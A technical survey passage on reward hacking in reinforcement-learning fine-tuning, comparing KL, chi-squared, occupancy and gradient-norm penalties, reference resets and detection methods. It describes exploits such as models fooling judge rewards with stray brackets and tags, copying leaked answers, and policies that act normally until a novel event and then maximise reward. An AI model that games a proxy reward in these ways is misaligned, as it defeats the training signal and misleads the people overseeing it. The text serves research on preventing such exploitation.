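Raising an event's probability from q to a much larger p adds about p · log(p/q) nats to the KL divergence. As t grows, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t while the logarithm grows only as log t, so the added divergence approaches zero. With an exponential tail, q would be e⁻ᵗ and the logarithm would grow in proportion to t. The added divergence would then stay near c nats, and a larger gain would always require a higher limit on the divergence.

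This does not increase the true reward. If the true reward has a light tail, its average must return to the reference model's value as the KL shrinks to zero. If the proxy's high scores come from errors, the policy in the last row matches the reference model except for one response in a million, which the proxy greatly overrates. The formula for the exact optimum also fails, because the normalising constant Z is infinite for every penalty strength.

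The result is much better when the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit, as long as the true reward has no upper bound. If the error and the true reward are both normally distributed, optimisation raises them in proportion to their variances, so part of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward.

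Independence between the proxy's error and the true reward is a strong assumption. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy adds noise with variance 4 to responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, but scores all others exactly. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but its highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle band, so selecting for them never raises the average true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, state that the average approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, the top of the band, but their point stands.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why the gold scores of Gao and colleagues fell even though reward models appear to have light tails.

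Their evidence about tails comes from two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would give the same KL divergence.

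These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. They are also weak evidence about other kinds of reward, such as a trading agent's profit, which is heavy-tailed because financial returns are.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. A response with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a batch, so its score will almost never affect the gradient. The risk is greater if training can reach extreme scores gradually, through responses that are each a little more overrated than the last. In that case, the mean proxy reward would be far above the median because a few responses would supply most of the gain, while the KL would stay on target. Logging the highest scores in each batch and reading those responses would reveal the problem.

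A controller that holds KL at a target may make matters worse. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust how good its ordinary responses are, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severely. Once severe exploits account for most of the average proxy reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses frees up KL and barely reduces that average, while exploiting less often would reduce it a lot. From this informal argument, they expect the true reward to end near the reference model's level.

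Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes its heavy tail. A checker that gives 0 or 1 therefore avoids this failure, though it can still fail in other ways. Clipping does harm when extreme values reflect real outcomes. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits and losses receives the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for any other loss beyond the limit.

Another remedy is to replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which depends on a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this bounds the proxy reward at a fixed budget for "sub-Weibull" tails, which can be heavier than exponential but are lighter than the 1/t³ tail in the table.

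A hard limit on weight distance would at least keep the gain finite. If it kept every response's log-probability within L of its starting value, no response could become more than eᴸ times as likely, so the average of a non-negative reward could rise by at most that factor. But the exploit in the table's first row needs an L of only 16 (e¹⁶ is about 9 million). Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.016 per token, so a limit loose enough for useful training would probably leave room for the exploit.

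### Small changes in action, large changes in situation

An agent that acts repeatedly affects the situations it faces later. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator in which a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The true reward measures health, while the proxy mainly rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes almost the same individual actions, but its patients end up with glucose far outside the healthy range.

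Suppose the reference policy chooses the lower of two doses half the time, and training raises this to 55%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.005 nats per action. But over 1,000 actions, the expected number of low doses rises from 500 to 550, which is more than three standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The divergence over the whole sequence is 5 nats, which is easy to miss when looking only at the average per action.

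Summing the divergence over steps would detect it, but would also penalise changes in action that make no difference to the patient. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. They prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, whatever its scale, is guaranteed to prevent exploitation in every environment. In their counterexample, a policy doubles the tiny chance, at each step, of moving from a good state to a bad one it can never leave.

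#### Correlation and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and ending with less true reward than the reference policy earns. This is stricter than the usual meaning of exploitation, because a model that has lost half of an earlier gain in true reward is still above its starting point and so does not count as reward hacking.

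In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Optimising average speed produces self-driving cars that block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves fast while the cars waiting to join are stuck indefinitely.

Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P − Q)²/Q,

which is also the average of P/Q over the new distribution, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. For a shift from 50% to 80% long summaries, χ² is 0.36 and KL is 0.19. For a response that goes from one in a million to 1%, χ² is about 100 and KL is 0.08. The two therefore treat moderate shifts alike, up to a factor of about two, but chi-squared is far more severe on responses that were once very rare.

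In the proof, both rewards are in units of standard deviations, and the proxy is r times the true reward plus a remainder whose variance under the reference policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy's gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

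The same inequality rules out the heavy-tail exploit for any reward with finite variance. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, χ² rises from about 10⁵ to 10⁷ to 10⁹ as KL falls toward zero. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that chi-squared penalties give guarantees that KL penalties cannot, and extends their analysis to robots that plan by sampling actions.

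#### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and insulin, they used a pandemic simulator, a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained against a small reward model and scored by a larger one. The tomato proxy wrongly rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds; higher is better.

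| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
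| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For insulin, the improvement over the reference policy came almost entirely from penalising occupancy instead of actions. The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered for insulin but mattered a lot for tomatoes.

For the language model, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, but the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so this experiment supports replacing KL in ordinary chat training less strongly than the theory does. The researchers also chose the best penalty strength for each result by looking at the true reward, which a team without access to it could not do. However, chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

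The table has no occupancy results for the language model because they would be the same as the action-distribution results. A single reply to a prompt is one action, with no later states for it to affect. Treating each token as an action doesn't change this for KL, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two can differ once a model uses tools or holds long conversations, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

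#### Limits of the guarantee

Occupancy is hard to measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and estimate the divergence from its output. In some environments, their theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less favourable results from four small grid environments. For each of ten seeds, it checks whether any strength of chi-squared occupancy penalty ranks a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the proxy. With one way of choosing actions, such a strength existed for every seed in one environment and for none in the other three. With another, it existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four environments. The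 test covers only three fixed policies per seed, so a penalised run might still find a better policy in between. But the results show that a penalty can rule out large useful changes along with the exploit.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation r. With the proxy's gain G in standard deviations, they guarantee a true gain of at least

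rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

This bound is tighter, as the earlier example with two flat directions shows. In its softened version, r was 0.32 and χ² was about 1. The output anchor had G = 1.00. For that value, the original theorem guarantees a gain of 0.16 standard deviations of true reward, and the new one guarantees 0.32, which is exactly what the model gained. The weight anchor had G = 0.71, which gives a new bound of −0.45, exactly the loss when the sensitive direction was the harmful one. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's experiments, their method had better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues.

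A weight anchor would probably not prevent the drift in the insulin example. Giving slightly less insulin in every situation is a small, uniform change, so a small weight change in a sensitive direction may be enough to produce it.

### Situations the penalty does not reach

Both chi-squared theorems require that the new policy never do anything the reference policy has zero probability of doing. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation places no constraint on the true reward in those cases, so the true reward could be arbitrarily low. A language model gives every text some probability, so the condition holds in theory, but training estimates the divergence only on the training prompts.

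The model's outputs can change a lot on prompts outside the training set while the logged KL and the proxy reward look normal, so only tests on such prompts reveal the change. The results of Kaczér and colleagues make adding such prompts to the penalty the best-supported remedy. The case for a weight anchor is also strongest here, although it is an inference from the small-move calculation.

Wider coverage helps only if the reference model behaves well in the added situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that has learned to predict what trusted people do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to many actions those people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make one of these actions more likely with only a modest increase in KL divergence from the reference.

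A fine-tuned model can stay close to the predictor and still be far from the people the predictor imitates. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, but the predictor gives it a 0.5% chance. A fine-tuned model that matches the predictor exactly has zero KL from the predictor but infinite KL from the people, because it gives some probability to an action they never take.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealised predictor that gives weight to every computable pattern, and more to simpler ones. One such pattern is "behave as usual until a new kind of event occurs, then maximise the reward". If the event is simple to describe and has never happened before, the past data are consistent with this pattern. The predictor must therefore give it some weight, and the total KL needed to follow it is limited by the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the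 reward. This limit doesn't grow with the number of actions the agent takes afterwards.

More training data helps extremely slowly because it rules out only events that have already occurred, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A tight KL limit over the agent's whole lifetime would still work, but it would also restrict useful changes.

Real language models are not idealised predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned one by reinforcement learning, with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The reference did not give simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. Cohen and colleagues describe the results as bad but not catastrophic, and they consider current systems too weak to show the full failure.

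They do not blame KL itself, since total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event, would be worse. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let the policy take a disastrous action 1% of the time, even if the reference perfectly copied people who never take it. The KL would then be infinite, so any finite KL limit would forbid the action.

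They propose replacing the reference with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted people would do. In theory, this removes the spare probability that training exploits, but the method takes too much computation to run exactly, and they had no way to test it. A weight anchor probably wouldn't solve the problem, because it would hold the model near the same uncertain predictor, and a small change in the weights may be enough to amplify a simple behaviour to which the predictor already assigns some probability.

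## Resetting the reference or penalising the reward gradient

Cohen and colleagues would replace the reference model with a more cautious one. A simpler change, called a reference reset, is to keep the KL penalty but replace its reference with a frozen copy of the current model every R steps. The original reason for doing this, given in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, and the updates shrink. The paper's recipe also restarts the optimiser's running averages at each reset.

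### At the exact optimum, resets only weaken the penalty

Call the training between two resets a round. The first round's optimum is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The second round starts from that distribution and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the optimum is proportional to

π₀ · exp(i·r/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/i)).

This is the optimum for a single penalty of strength β/i, measured from the original model. Five rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent to one long run at β = 0.06.

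Each round therefore lets the model move further along a flat reward direction. In the two-variable summariser with λ = 0.1, each round adds 2 to the extra length v. The true reward is close to its maximum after one round but about −2 after five. The logged KL also returns to zero at each reset, so a team that uses resets should keep logging the divergence from the original model.

### In practice, resets did better than a smaller β

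Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on Reddit summarisation, with a separate gold reward model as the true reward. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and a tuned β, and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model (68.5% to 76.4%) and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (54.1% to 70.2%), but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% to 82.0%).

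A weaker penalty does not explain these gains. After 1,200 steps, Pythia runs with resets at β = 0.3 had similar proxy rewards to runs without resets at β = 0.06, as the formula predicts, but much higher gold rewards. No fixed β matched the resets on a plot of gold score against KL from the original model. Lowering β to β/i in round i closed only part of the gap.

Their explanation is about the path training takes. In each round, the norm of the reward gradient spikes while the reward climbs, then falls after the reward levels off. The largest loss of proxy reward among 32 random perturbations of the weights falls with it, as does the reward model's error on fresh pairs of responses. A long round may therefore leave the model in a region where the reward model is accurate, and the next round starts from there. Longer rounds gave better results, although the researchers used 200 steps because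 longer rounds take more compute. The evidence from these three quantities is correlational, and they could all fall simply because the model has stopped changing quickly.

A much smaller experiment confirms that the path training takes can affect the result. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a multiplication model so small that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. Their checker accepted some wrong answers, which initially made up 12.8% of the accepted answers. At the exact optimum that share is the same for every β, so resets could not change it either. Actual training cut the share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and tripling the learning rate raised it by about 60 percentage points.

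### A reference that follows the model

Instead of jumping every few hundred steps, the reference can trail behind. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update its weights at each step to m times their old value plus (1 − m) times the current model's. With their small-step approximation, one can work out what happens in a flat direction with a steady slope. The gap between model and reference settles at a constant size, and the model keeps moving at a fraction

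(1 − m)/(1 − m + ηβf)

of its unanchored speed, where η is the learning rate and f the sensitivity. With m = 0.99 and ηβf = 0.01, that is half speed. A trailing reference slows travel along a flat direction but never stops it.

Zhang and Ba report higher accuracy than with a fixed reference, at 53.9% against 50.8% on olympiad mathematics and 45.8% against 29.7% on questions that require web-style search. They changed the KL estimator at the same time, and they did not measure exploitation.

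He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep a pull toward the original model as well. Their objective, presented at the ICLR conference, subtracts

β · [c · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − c) · KL(π‖πₜ)],

where πₜ is the current model and c sets the balance. This equals a single KL penalty toward a blend of the two models, proportional to π₀ᶜ · πₜ¹⁻ᶜ. Repeating the update until the distribution stops changing gives π₀ · exp(r/(cβ)), suitably normalised. The method therefore ends, in theory, where an ordinary penalty of strength cβ would. For c = 0.1 and β = 0.05 that is 0.005. With c = 0 the limit disappears and the method amounts to a reset at every update.

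In practice the algorithm, DAR, trains on the model's own responses and weights each by (π₀/πₜ)ᶜ · exp(A/β), where A is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the average. DAR caps the weight at 20. If β = 0.05 and the first factor is 1, a response reaches the cap when its reward is only 0.15 standard deviations above average. Most good responses then get the same weight, so the trained model may end up far from the formula's optimum.

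DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model, averaged over three tasks, and GRPO won 85.2%. The two were level on harmlessness. He and colleagues also plot reward against KL, but they measure DAR's KL from the blended reference, so the plot does not show which method stays closer to the original model. Their test of c is more informative about exploitation. As they lowered c, scores and answer lengths rose together. At c = 0 the answers became needlessly long, and 8% of them had no end marker. Even a weak pull toward a fixed reference was evidently limiting length.

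### Penalising the squared gradient

The other proposal from Ackermann and colleagues drops the reference model. Let J be the expected proxy reward. Training maximises

J − (γ/2)‖∇J‖²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights θ. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Sample responses and compute g, the gradient of the loss −J.
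2. Move the weights temporarily to θ + εg, where the reward is slightly lower, and compute the gradient g′ on the same responses.
3. Restore the weights and give the optimiser g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

They use ε = 0.001. Their pseudocode has γ in the last step where the paper's equation has γ/2, so anyone copying a value of γ needs to check which version it belongs to. In the mathematics experiments γ equalled ε, which reduces the pseudocode's step to g′ alone. Computing the second gradient raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

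In a direction where the proxy has slope s and second derivative κ, the update becomes s(1 − γκ). The step reverses where the reward curves upward sharply enough that κ exceeds 1/γ, and the penalty has no effect where κ is zero. The exact penalty is zero at the top of any peak, however narrow, because the slope there is zero, so the method works mainly by changing which peak training reaches.

### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

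The theoretical case for the penalty has three steps.

1. A small gradient norm means that small changes in the weights cost little reward, so the penalty favours flat optima.
2. At a flat optimum, two similar responses from the model rarely get very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses always have similar true rewards, any such pair with very different proxy rewards must be an error by the proxy.

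The last step comes with a bound. Suppose two responses within a distance δ can differ by at most Lδ in true reward, and let P be the share of sampled pairs that are within δ but differ by more than K in proxy reward. For K above Lδ, the proxy's excess loss in predicting preferences is at least

2 · [S(K) − S(Lδ)]² · P,

where S is the logistic function. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.1 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025 nats per comparison.

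The second step assumes a smooth proxy and continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, but text is neither continuous nor normally distributed. The third step is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Under the bound, sharp differences between similar responses prove that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can also be wrong. For example, a reward model that adds 0.2 for each unit of length gives similar summaries almost the same score and is still wrong about long ones.

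### Results against a KL penalty and no penalty

The table gives win rates on AlpacaFarm (general instructions) and accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
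| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The last row shows the clearest exploitation. The model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% while it trained to raise its score from a judge of its own size. In the smaller model's run, the exploit was excess brackets and invented tags.

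The gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty is less certain than its lead over no penalty. On GSM8K, the researchers tuned neither β nor γ and used a higher learning rate with the gradient penalty. The AlpacaFarm comparison is fairer because they searched over strengths for each method. They also repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

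The gradient penalty looks less effective on summarisation. In single-seed tests, its best score was 58.4%, whereas the same Pythia model reached 62.2% with a KL penalty and 78.1% with resets, though run lengths may have differed. Drawing new responses for the second gradient, as the mathematics strictly requires, lowered the best score to 53.0%, so the theory probably doesn't fully explain why the method works.

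### A rising gradient norm as a warning

In the runs that used a model as judge and had no penalty, the gradient norm rose as exploitation began and true accuracy fell. A team can log this norm with almost no extra computation and without knowing the true reward.

Such a rise can happen as an exploit spreads. Suppose the exploit earns an extra reward of 1, and the probability p of using it is a logistic function of a single weight. The slope of the expected extra reward with respect to that weight is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when the model uses the exploit 1% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.01 again at 99%. The norm therefore rises while the exploit spreads and falls once the model uses it most of the time, so a low norm late in a run doesn't rule out exploitation. A rise is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because the norm also rises when a useful habit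 spreads and spikes early in each round between resets.

The direction of a gradient may be more informative than its size. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) rescale the gradient of each response's log-probability to length one, sort the resulting vectors into two clusters, and label each cluster by inspecting 16 examples. On logic puzzles, their method reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 80%, compared with roughly 60% and 40% for two methods based on the written reasoning. It worked less well when more than 90% of responses were exploits.

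### Surviving a nudge and surviving a long journey

The gradient penalty protects against small perturbations that change the reward abruptly, and an anchor protects against long travel where the proxy never turns down. Adding one variable to the summariser separates the two. Let w be the use of a formatting trick that fools the reward model, with

- proxy reward = 2u − u² + 0.2v + 10w², for w up to 0.5, where the bonus peaks
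- true reward = 2u − u² + 0.2v − 0.05v² − 4w²

Suppose chance has moved w to 0.01, and that training runs long enough to take an unrestrained v to 20.

| Method | u | v | w | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | −16 |
| Gradient penalty, γ = 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| Weight anchor, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight anchor, λ = 25 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty and anchor, γ = λ = 0.1 | 0.96 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

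The gradient penalty helps with the trick. The proxy's second derivative in w is 20, so the step is 20w · (1 − 2), which sends w back to zero. A weight anchor needs a λ above 20 to do the same, and at that strength it also prevents nearly all the useful learning. (The gradient penalty would equally suppress a useful skill whose reward accelerated in this way.)

Only the anchor helps with length. The slope in v is 0.2 everywhere, so the gradient penalty is the same for short and long summaries and does not discourage longer ones. Monitoring the gradient norm would not reveal the problem either, because the norm falls from about 2 to 0.2 as u reaches its optimum, then stays there while the true reward collapses.

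### Later tests and replies

Deng and colleagues included the gradient penalty as a baseline in experiments on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. With the gradient penalty, true reward peaked at 0.51, fell to 0.39 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Without it, true reward was 0.19 after one pass and also zero after two. Every run had a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), so adding the gradient penalty to a weak KL penalty did not prevent exploitation. Copying a leaked answer works on every problem and probably survives small changes in the weights, which would make it an example of the flat but wrong optimum that Ackermann and colleagues warn about. This is one small workshop study, and the outcome may depend on the strength of the gradient penalty.

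Other work extends the idea of flatness but doesn't settle that problem. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) links sharp regions of the reward to exploitation in image generators, but its evidence is mostly proxy scores and a limited human study. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) optimises for reward that stays high across nearby output distributions instead of nearby weights. This avoids one weakness of the gradient norm, which changes when someone rescales a neuron without altering the model's behaviour.

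Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general reply. If a checker accepts every response, the reward gradient is zero everywhere, so the gradient penalty has no effect, however many answers are wrong. A KL penalty with coefficient β still limits how far the model moves. For rewards of 0 and 1, they show that under exact gradient ascent, a model that starts at the reference with acceptance rate p₀ keeps a KL divergence from the reference of at most (1 − p₀)/β nats. The probability of an accepted error changes by at most the square root of half that divergence. With p₀ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, however, the first bound is 14 nats, which makes the second greater than 1 and therefore uninformative.

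They also prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Swapping which accepted answers are right and which are wrong would leave the training record unchanged, including every KL value and gradient norm. They propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to correct the update. In their language-model experiment, ordinary training raised the checker's reward but lowered correctness, and the audits reversed that decline.
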